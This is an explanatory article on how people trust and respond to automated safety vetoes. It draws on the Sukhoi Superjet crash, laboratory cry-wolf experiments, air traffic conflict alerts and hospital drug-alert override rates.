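# Human Trust in the Safety Vetoes of Autonomous Systems

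## What calibrated trust in a safety veto means

Many automated systems contain a component that checks an action before it takes full effect and can warn about it, block it or replace it with something safer. Such a component is a gatekeeper, and its objection is a veto. Gatekeepers in airliners check for high ground, and those in hospital software check for dangerous prescriptions. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, increasingly have them too.

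How much safety a gatekeeper adds depends on how people respond to it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, say the aim is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Even experts find it hard to calibrate their trust this way.

### Ten seconds over Mount Salak

On 9 May 2012 a Russian crew took off from Jakarta in a Sukhoi Superjet, then a new regional airliner, to show it to potential customers. The captain descended to 6,000 feet and circled, chatting with a customer's representative in the cockpit. Cloud hid the mountains nearby. As he began the turn for home, a recorded voice said "Terrain ahead, pull up" and then, six times, "Avoid terrain". The co-pilot asked, "What is that?" Ten seconds after the first warning the captain switched the warning system off, saying "may be ... data base". Twenty-eight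 seconds later the aircraft hit a nearly vertical ridge, killing all 45 people on board.

The warning was correct. According to the Indonesian National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), test pilots who reran the flight in a simulator found that a proper response up to 24 seconds after the first warning would have saved the aircraft. The captain therefore still had 14 seconds when he silenced the warning. He had been the lead test pilot when Sukhoi certified this warning system on the Superjet, and had taken part in nine test flights of it, totaling almost 24 hours.

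### Who can overrule whom

The terrain warning was a soft veto, which the operator can override, unlike a hard veto. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates the difference with Airbus and Boeing. Airbus sets hard limits, which stop the pilot from flying the aircraft into a state where it would break up or go out of control. Boeing's limits are soft, so the pilot is warned but can exceed them. Both makers have good safety records, and both have had accidents in which the automation played a part, so the comparison doesn't settle which kind of veto is better.

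Even with a hard veto, people still have to decide whether to trust the system, but they do so earlier, when deciding whether to buy it, switch it on or leave it on. Often a different person makes that decision. This is one reason to distinguish the operator, who handles the system directly, from the commander, who is responsible for the decision. On the Superjet, one man was both. In a larger organisation, the commander may see only the system's output and have to judge the system by what other people say about it. In a 1995 experiment, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowdown.

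People can hold vetoes over machines as well. A person "in the loop" must approve each action before it happens. A person "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts by itself, and can step in to stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or unsure, the action waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second. Some air defence systems offer both modes.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that having a human in the loop is not automatically the safe option. F/A-18 fighter pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the climb-out better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to stay "out of the loop" while watching closely. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions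 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a US defence establishment that cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Trust is an attitude, obeying is a behaviour

In the standard account of trust in machines, a review titled *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. The agent can be a person or a machine. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Someone may therefore trust a system but not use it, for example because they have no time to engage it.

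Two kinds of behaviour matter for vetoes. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance is carrying on without checking when it is silent. (Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for any use of automation.) Unlike trust, both can be observed. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, for instance, describes scoring reliance by counting how often users leave the automation alone when no alert is showing. Compliance and reliance can also change separately. Laboratory experiments have found that false alarms mostly reduce compliance, while missed dangers mostly reduce reliance.

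Whether people use an automated system does not reliably show how much they trust it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which people reported high trust in an automatic controller but chose to work by hand, and others in which people reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, usually because they had too much else to do. Self-confidence also matters. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The Superjet captain may have known the area he was flying over, or believed he did. He seems to have thought the land around him was flat, which would have made a warning about mountains harder to believe.

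Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can be based. Performance is the system's record of getting things right. Process is how the system works and whether that method suits the present situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and therefore whether the operator is using it for the job they intended. A new operator may at first know only the system's stated purpose and learn its record of performance later. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile.

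The purpose of the Superjet's warning system was plain, to keep the aircraft from flying into the ground, and few pilots can have seen more of its performance than the captain. Its process was to project the flight path up to two minutes ahead and check it against a stored map of terrain heights. Anyone who knows this also knows that an error in the map could produce a false warning, which is how the captain explained the warning he received. His expertise may have made it easier for him to dismiss the warning. This is a guess about a dead man's reasoning, but it is a reason not to assume that knowing more about a machine always leads to better-placed trust in it.

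Lee and See also describe well-placed trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment rather than to the machine in general. The manual for the Superjet's warning system called for this specificity. It told crews to switch off the forward-looking function at airports known to set off false alerts, and elsewhere to act on a red warning at once. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise ties calibration to the conditions that users actually meet.

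A good decision depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on calibrated trust. A pilot in cloud who thinks a terrain warning is probably false should still climb, because a needless climb wastes a little fuel and causes some embarrassment, while ignoring a real warning could be fatal.

### Bias, aversion and fatigue

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. Disuse is an older, broader term. Drnec and colleagues trace it to two common causes: people expect a great deal of a machine and then see it make unexpected errors, or they have more confidence in their own skill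 at the task.

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention and response that follows from receiving many alerts, most of them unhelpful. Some are false alarms, which report a danger that isn't there. Others are nuisance alarms, which are technically correct but useless to the operator or too early. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how the problem arises. Designers want to miss as few dangers as possible, so they set a very low threshold of evidence for sounding the alarm. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators tend to respond slowly or stop responding, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. However, in an experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers ignored the warning cues whether or not they were mostly reliable, and some other simulator studies have found similar compliance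 at quite different rates of false alarms. Fatigue can also be partly reasonable, because useless alerts take attention away from other things. On the Superjet, the co-pilot's "What is that?" sounds like surprise, which people are unlikely to show at an alarm they are tired of hearing.

Crossing what the machine got right or wrong with what the person did about it gives four outcomes.

| | Person follows the machine | Person rejects the machine |
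|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right** | Good advice used | Good advice wasted; a pattern of this suggests algorithm aversion |
| **Machine is wrong** | Error let through; a pattern of this suggests automation bias | Error caught |

"Follows" here includes relying on the system's silence as well as complying with its alerts. One entry in a bad cell is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased person who cannot tell good advice from bad, and follows a machine that is usually right, will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Better evidence comes from how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, the two rates that *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, identifies as important.

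Both are necessary, as an invented example shows. Suppose a machine gives advice 100 times and is right 80 times. An operator follows 68 of the 80 correct pieces of advice and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The operator has accepted advice 80 times, which matches the machine's accuracy, so a supervisor who looked only at the total would call the operator well calibrated. But the operator has rejected 12 correct pieces of advice and accepted 12 wrong ones, making 24 mistakes where the machine alone would have made 20. The operator trusted the machine too little in some cases and too much in others, so telling them to trust it more, or less, would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

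Something like this happened on the Superjet within about two minutes. While the aircraft was heading north-east, towards the sea, the captain called up the terrain display for his guest, and it showed no high ground. "But no problem with terrain at this moment," he said, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and the guest agreed that it was flat. The investigators thought this exchange might have persuaded the captain that the whole area was flat. The display was right about the land ahead, but he seems to have assumed the same was true of land it wasn't showing. Then the same system gave a correct alarm and he rejected it.

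The system's design made its silence easy to misread. In straight flight it searched only a narrow strip ahead, to avoid needless alerts about hills off to the side, and it widened the search when the aircraft began to turn. The final turn started four seconds before the first warning. Until then, silence had meant only that the strip ahead was clear, and there could still be mountains to either side.

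### Why experience is a poor teacher

Practice may not correct such errors, because it gives people lopsided evidence about vetoes. A pilot in cloud who obeys a terrain warning and climbs away may never find out whether there was a ridge, since the flight continues in the same way either way. He does notice the delay. If he ignores the warning and nothing happens, he learns, or thinks he learns, that the warning was false. Only an override visibly tests the veto, and where real danger is rare, most overrides will seem to show that the veto was wrong. Overriding a correct veto can be fatal, so the people with the strongest evidence in its favour may not survive to report it.

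Research on automation in general supports parts of this argument. Lee and See describe a loop in which people don't use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do, and trust has no chance to grow. They also report that a system's worst behaviour weighs most heavily on trust, and that a bad start leaves a mark even after reliability improves. Trust has inertia as well. In experiments by Lee and Moray, a first-order differential equation described its movement, which in its simplest form is

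*dT/dt = (P − T)/τ*

where *T* is trust, *P* is the level that the system's current performance would justify, and *τ* is a time constant that sets how fast the gap closes. Models of this kind accounted for between 60 and 86 percent of the variation in how operators used the automation. But the equation has trust moving towards *P*, and so takes for granted that operators can see how the system is performing. After an obeyed veto they often can't.

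Silence has the opposite effect. When danger is rare, carrying on without checking nearly always turns out well, and each uneventful hour makes the next check seem less necessary. Lee and See note that people monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. An operator using one machine for one job could therefore learn to rely too much on its silence and comply too little with its alarms.

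Some vetoes can still be checked afterwards. A pilot may come out of cloud and see the ridge he has just avoided, and an organisation can replay events in a simulator or review the logs. Under the manual for the Superjet's system, a pilot who doubted its alerts could switch off the forward-looking function and ask the manufacturer's technical support to analyse the event. This is a sensible way to find a faulty map, but only if the aircraft lands safely. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), which deals with business decisions whose results arrive late, recommends checking the assumptions and the quality of the evidence before the outcome is known.

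Even when the outcome of an override is known, it can mislead people about whether the veto was worth obeying. If one in fifty of the actions that a gatekeeper blocks would end in disaster, 49 in fifty overrides will look like proof of a false alarm, even though the vetoes may have been worth obeying. Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Calibration presupposes that somebody can say whether the machine was right, and they argue that nobody can for many decisions, because the goals are unclear or the consequences unknowable. They accept the idea for well-defined problems. A terrain warning concerns a very well-defined problem, because there is either a mountain ahead or there isn't. Calibration fits less well when vetoes depend on judgement, such as whether an attack would do too much harm to civilians.

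Any case of a veto heeded or ignored therefore raises four questions: what the machine did, what the person did, what evidence shows why, and what the interface had shown the person about the machine's limits. For Mount Salak, the flight recorders establish the first two almost to the second. The evidence for why is limited to a few words about a database and what investigators could infer from the preceding minutes. As for the interface, the screens showed a solid red block one to three nautical miles away until the captain's action cleared it, and the manual allowed for alerts that a pilot might reasonably doubt.

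## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and missed alarms

Any gatekeeper that works from uncertain evidence will sometimes object to a safe action and sometimes let a dangerous one through. How often it makes each mistake depends partly on how well it tells safe actions from dangerous ones and partly on where its designers set the threshold for objecting. Since the 1980s psychologists have tested how people respond to the two mistakes, mostly with students at computer screens. Their results help explain how people can end up less safe with a gatekeeper that catches more dangers.

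### Trading misses for false alarms

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe a detector that works from noisy evidence. Imagine that a gatekeeper gives every proposed action a danger score. Dangerous actions tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. A dangerous action that scores above the threshold is a hit, and one that scores below it is a miss. A safe action above the threshold is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but it also turns some correct rejections into false alarms. (Psychologists call a low threshold "liberal", since it is generous with alarms, although the gatekeeper is being conservative about what it lets through.)

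A gatekeeper's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average scores of dangerous and safe actions, measured in standard deviations. Better sensors or a better model can raise it, but moving the threshold can't. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a simulated alarm that caught 80% of faults and also went off for 40% of sound products, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, resetting that alarm to catch 95% of faults would raise its false-alarm rate to about 71%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 10% would reduce the share of faults caught to about 43%.

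The best place for the threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that an action is dangerous. Letting it through costs *p* × *C*_miss on average, where *C*_miss is the cost of a missed danger. Objecting costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, where *C*_false is the cost of a needless objection. The gatekeeper should object when letting the action through would cost more, which rearranges to

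*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a missed danger is 99 times as harmful as a needless objection, the gatekeeper should object whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, and it will rightly raise many false alarms. But this rule assumes that each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, separate from the others. If a false alarm also makes the operator less likely to heed the next true alarm, it does more harm than the interruption alone, and the threshold should be higher.

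What operators see is mostly alerts and what comes of them, so the figure they are likely to pick up is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct:

PPV = *Hb* / (*Hb* + *F*(1 − *b*))

Here *H* is the share of dangerous actions that the gatekeeper catches, *F* is the share of safe actions that set it off, and *b* is the base rate. The PPV depends heavily on the base rate. Manzey and colleagues kept their alarm the same and changed only how common faults were, from about 5% of products to about 82%, and the PPV rose from 10% to 90%.

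### Two gates and ten dangerous actions

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a gatekeeper when danger is rare. Suppose an organisation checks 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Gate A catches 99% of the dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 5% of the safe ones. Gate B catches 90% and raises a false alarm on 0.1%. An operator spends 30 seconds reviewing each alert. Suppose also that operators override 90% of A's correct alerts, because its false alarms have worn them down, but only 10% of B's.

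| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | about 509 | about 19 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1.9% | 47% |
| Time spent on review | over 4 hours | under 10 minutes |
| Dangerous actions that pass, soft veto | about 9 | 1.9 |
| Dangerous actions that pass, hard veto | 0.1 | 1 |
| Safe actions blocked, hard veto | about 500 | about 10 |

With soft vetoes, gate A catches more dangerous actions than gate B but ends up letting through almost five times as many. With hard vetoes, A lets through fewer than B because nobody can override it, but it also blocks about 500 safe actions. Compared with B, it stops 0.9 more dangerous actions and about 490 more safe ones, so it is worth using only if a dangerous action does more than about 540 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one.

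The override rates are assumptions, though doctors in many hospitals override most of the drug-safety alerts they see. Gate A would still let fewer dangerous actions through than B if operators overrode fewer than about 18% of its correct alerts. The comparison also favors B a little because B is a slightly better detector, with a *d′* of about 4.4 against A's 4.0. If A's threshold were raised until it gave as few false alarms as B, it would catch 81% of dangerous actions. With B's override rate, about 2.7 of the ten dangerous actions would then pass, still far fewer than the nine that pass at A's original threshold. The case for the quieter gate therefore depends mainly on how people react to false alarms, and there is experimental evidence on that.

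### How people answer alarms that are often wrong

The phrase "cry-wolf effect" owes much to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is about the loss of credibility after a false alarm. It covers the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, protective behaviour under time pressure, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm was false.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) measured the effect by interrupting 138 students during a main task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, for example answering roughly half of the alarms when half were true. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none. The alarm's urgency and the main task's difficulty had only modest effects on response rates.

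People who answer alarms only as often as the alarms are true can make more mistakes than people who answer every alarm. The hypothetical operator who accepted advice exactly as often as the machine was right made more mistakes than the machine for the same reason. If three quarters of alarms are true and nothing else distinguishes the true from the false, a person who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random three quarters is right only 62.5% of the time.

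Manzey and colleagues found more all-or-none behaviour. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, filling orders that needed mental arithmetic while an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. They had five seconds to send a flagged container back for rework or let it pass, and they could not check whether the alarm was right. After a practice round, the experimenters told them exactly how often the alarm was right. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some and skipped others, and three answered nearly all. Of the 21 whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 answered nearly all.

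The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was mostly a sensible response to unreliable alarms. The students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for either kind of mistake, so the threshold rule puts the cut-off at 50%. If an alarm is less likely than that to be true, the best policy is to ignore every alarm. Ignoring alarms also left more time to fill orders, and the groups with less reliable alarms did fill more.

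The same behaviour can be a serious error when a miss does far more harm than a needless stop. Only 1.9% of Gate A's alerts are correct, but obeying all of them would still be better than ignoring all of them if allowing a dangerous action did more than about 50 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

Responses may also deteriorate quickly once reliability falls below a certain level. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Getty and others in which people responded promptly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

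### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

In work published in 2001 and 2004, the engineer Joachim Meyer proposed that compliance and reliance are separate responses with separate causes. People's readiness to comply with an alarm should depend on how often its warnings have been right, while their reliance on its silence should depend on its negative predictive value, the share of silences during which there was no danger. If Meyer is right, false alarms should weaken only compliance and misses only reliance, so a designer could choose which one to weaken.

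Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group worked without help, and a second had a voice alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right on only 60% of trials. Over 80 trials, 40 of them with a real failure, one alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The experimenters told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

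False alarms hurt performance on the gauge task more than missed alarms did. Students took on average 0.42 seconds to report a failure with the perfect alarm, 0.82 with no alarm, 0.88 with the alarm that missed failures, and 1.91 with the one that gave false alarms. Students with the false-alarm-prone system were also less accurate than those working unaided. They agreed with 93% of its true alarms and only 35% of its false ones, so they were not ignoring it. They seem to have checked the gauge each time before answering, which slowed them down.

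The effects of misses matched Meyer's account. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to it as fast as students with the perfect alarm did, in 0.37 seconds against 0.41, but they watched the gauge more closely when the alarm was silent.

Even when the alarm was silent, students with the false-alarm-prone system steered worse than students with the perfect alarm. They knew their system never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge during those periods, but their worse steering suggests that they were still looking at it. A year earlier, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had tracked people's eyes during simulated drone flights with aids that were 60% reliable. According to Dixon and colleagues, a high rate of false alarms in that study also drew people's gaze towards the instruments and away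 from their other tasks.

One explanation is that people notice a false alarm immediately and find it annoying, whereas they may notice a miss only later or not at all. After false alarms, they may then conclude that the whole system is unreliable, even when it is silent. Dixon and colleagues also offer an explanation that has little to do with trust. The false-alarm-prone system gave alerts on 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone one on eight, so one group was interrupted nine times as often. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It was also small, with about eight students per group, and failures were far more common than in most real control rooms.

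Later evidence on this spillover is divided. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler found some in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance depended only on how accurate the alarms had been, but both false alarms and misses reduced reliance. Manzey and colleagues found no spillover. Their students relied on silence even when nine in ten alarms were false, as long as silence was nearly always right. When students were allowed to check, a fall in the negative predictive value from 98% to 93% raised the share of silences they checked from almost none to about 40%, even though the alarms had become more accurate. A few misses can therefore considerably reduce reliance on a gatekeeper. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is much stronger than the evidence that they also reduce reliance.

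Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed earlier experiments in 2007 and estimated that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one if it was right less than about 70% of the time. The figure is a useful warning about poor aids, but it doesn't apply well to rare dangers. Gate A is right about 95% of the time because it stays silent on thousands of safe actions. A gate that never objected to anything would be right 99.9% of the time but would catch no dangers. For a safety veto, PPV and the share of dangers caught are much more informative than overall reliability.

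Two experiments with drivers in 2026 produced results similar to those of Dixon and colleagues. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, 46 drivers watched short dashcam clips, each containing a hazard, and reported which side of the road it was on. A warning system beeped before or at the same time as most hazards, missed 20% of them, and never gave a false alarm. The beeps helped, and earlier beeps helped more. Drivers located the hazard 77 milliseconds after it began to develop when they had half a second's notice, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep coincided with it.

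The researchers then tested 48 other drivers on a mixture of clips with and without hazards, and added false alarms. As noted earlier, these drivers ignored the cues even when 80% of them were right. The false alarms may not fully explain this, because hazards had also become less common, and drivers spotted so many without help that the beeps could add little. Still, drivers benefited from a warning system whose only errors were missed hazards, but not from one of similar overall reliability that also gave false alarms.

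### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers work with alerts that are wrong about as often as those in the laboratory, but a mistake could kill hundreds of people, whereas students in experiments risk a few euros or dollars. The controllers' software projects the paths of aircraft and raises a conflict alert when two seem likely to pass too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 such alerts at American centres that handle aircraft cruising between airports, expecting to find a cry-wolf effect. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

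Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a companion paper by the same team on five facilities, reported that a higher rate of false alerts was not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other.

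This may be partly because too few of the alerts were false. Even in the worst condition, 42% of alerts were true, and Getty's participants still responded promptly when only 39% were. But that can't be the full explanation, because some students in Manzey's chemical plant experiment ignored nearly every alarm when half were true.

A bigger difference is that controllers can check an alarm against the radar screen, which shows the same two aircraft that the software has flagged, and they have usually been watching both for some time. Manzey and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating their experiment with 80 students who could inspect a container before deciding. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't fill orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. No student ignored 90% or more of the alarms, even in the group where 90% of alarms were false. That group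 checked most of its alarms and made the right decision 98% of the time, compared with 82% for a group whose alarms were usually true and who often accepted them without checking.

Among students whose alarms were right half the time or less, those who could check filled about a fifth fewer orders than those who couldn't. They also checked more than the points justified. Students facing alarms that were 90% reliable mostly accepted a one-in-ten chance of acting needlessly, while those facing alarms that were 10% reliable would not accept the same chance of missing a fault. Perhaps missing a fault feels worse than acting needlessly, even when the penalty is the same. In a related result, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that the danger of a miss strongly influenced how people rated the AI. The experimenters expected people to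 judge false alarms more leniently for that reason.

Giving students a third task to do at the same time brought back some of the cry-wolf effect, though making each check take about 14 seconds changed little. When one alarm in ten was true, students with the third task ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When three in ten were true, checking was still the most common response. Controllers may therefore treat doubtful alerts very differently when they are busy than when their sector is quiet. There is also a hint of this in the air traffic data, where controllers relied on the alerting system more but complied with its alerts less when a conflict was hard to visualise, and so presumably hard to check by eye.

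People may also recover from false alarms when they can see whether an alarm was true. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, put 80 drivers in a motorway simulator that warned them three times of an ambulance or police car coming up behind. One warning was false. A single false warning was enough to produce a cry-wolf effect. Drivers who got it first were slow to move over for the next warning, which was true, and held up the emergency vehicle by 8.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first warning was true. By the last warning, which was true for everyone, the delays were 3.95 and 3.6 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. Seeing one emergency vehicle seems to have been enough to remove most of the effect.

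The controllers' good record is better evidence against a large cry-wolf effect in that setting than against a small one, which could still matter when any missed alert might lead to a collision. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true. If controllers ignored one true alert in a hundred, a sample of that size would contain two or three ignored alerts, too few to show whether they clustered at the centres with the most false alerts. Centres also differ in traffic and staffing, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than assigning people to alarms at random.

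A false-alert rate of 45% doesn't represent all air traffic alerts either. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at American control centres for cruising aircraft were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. According to *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. Controllers may have already dealt with the situation that triggered an unanswered alert, so a high rate of non-response doesn't show that they had stopped paying attention.

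*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports the worst figures, which come from West Africa. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that one system had produced over 11 months and judged 313 of them false, so only about one alert in 160 was real. The least reliable alarms in Manzey's experiments were true one time in ten, and in Bliss's one time in four. Many gatekeepers that guard against rare dangers, including Gate A, are right much less often than that, and people who keep checking when 10% of alarms are true may stop when only 1% are.

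Manzey and colleagues conclude that operators should have much less discretion over alarms they can't check. If more than half of the alarms are true, people will obey nearly all of them anyway, so designers might as well automate the response. If fewer are true and a miss would be disastrous, the organisation should give binding orders to respond every time, as airlines do for the system that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision. The other remedy they mention is a graded alarm, which shows how likely the danger is. Binding orders make a soft veto work more like a hard one and bring back the hard veto's main drawback, that people must act on every false alarm.

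## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

In many hospitals, doctors order drugs through software that checks each drug against the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies, age and kidney function, using a database of known dangers. If the software finds a match, it pauses the order and shows an alert. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, usually by picking a reason from a menu.

The rules behind these alerts are broad. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied allergy alerts at a 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama. Its software issues an alert if the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug itself, to another drug of the same class, or to one in the same broader allergen group. An order for furosemide, a diuretic, therefore triggers an alert if the patient once reacted to the antibiotic Bactrim.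 In 2023, fewer than one in ten of the hospital's 101,492 allergy alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list.

Researchers have measured alert fatigue more thoroughly with hospital drug-safety alerts than anywhere else, because the software logs every alert and what the doctor did next. Reviewers can also check the patient's chart to judge whether an override made sense. The share of true alerts is often lower than in any of the laboratory studies, where at least one alarm in ten was true. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 7.3% of 382 reviewed alerts in an emergency department were clinically relevant, though the researchers had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

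### What an override rate can show

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Two later reviews covered only drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reported an average override rate of 90%, and O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported 79.8%. Rates at individual hospitals can be higher. The Alabama doctors overrode 98.9% of their allergy alerts. At two Saudi hospitals covered by *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for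 an inpatient, and clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts.

Many of these overrides were appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors and pharmacists checked overrides against charts and guidelines and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The share was at least 63% in every study for allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts.

Clinicians with a lower override rate can still wrongly override a larger share of their alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined primary-care practices whose software had already dropped low-value interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode only 60% of the remaining alerts, and reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about 19% of all the alerts they saw. A hypothetical clinic that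 overrode 90% of its alerts, with 95% of the overrides appropriate, would wrongly override only 4.5%.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. As a rougher test, they suggest comparing alert types. If clinicians override every type at about the same rate, fatigue is a likely cause, whereas a high rate of wrong overrides for one type suggests that clinicians misjudge that danger.

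The Alabama figures look like fatigue by the rougher test, since doctors overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They may often have had a good reason, because the patient had received the same drug before in 70% of cases. But they also overrode 98.8% of alerts when the hospital had no record of an earlier dose, so knowledge of the patient's history can't explain much of the pattern. Physicians there told the researchers informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. The reasons logged in other hospitals, where "will monitor" is one of the most common, are therefore also poor evidence of what doctors were thinking.

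Masud and colleagues cite research linking inappropriate overrides of drug-safety alerts to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs. Harmful overrides are hard to single out because sensible ones are much more common and doctors make both with the same click.

### Overload or learned disregard?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two possible causes of fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more uninformative alerts than they have time to sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert the longer they are exposed to it. Reducing overload requires fewer alerts, whereas a hospital could reduce desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

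The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians at community health centres in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder. On that estimate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

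Ancker and colleagues read this as support for the overload explanation, and found no evidence of desensitisation. But they could test desensitisation on only six newly introduced reminders. For one of these, about flu vaccination, acceptance peaked early and then fell, probably because patients late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. The typical clinician was also receiving about 4,000 reminders a year, and might have learned to disregard reminders in general before any of the six appeared. But in an earlier study that they cite, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

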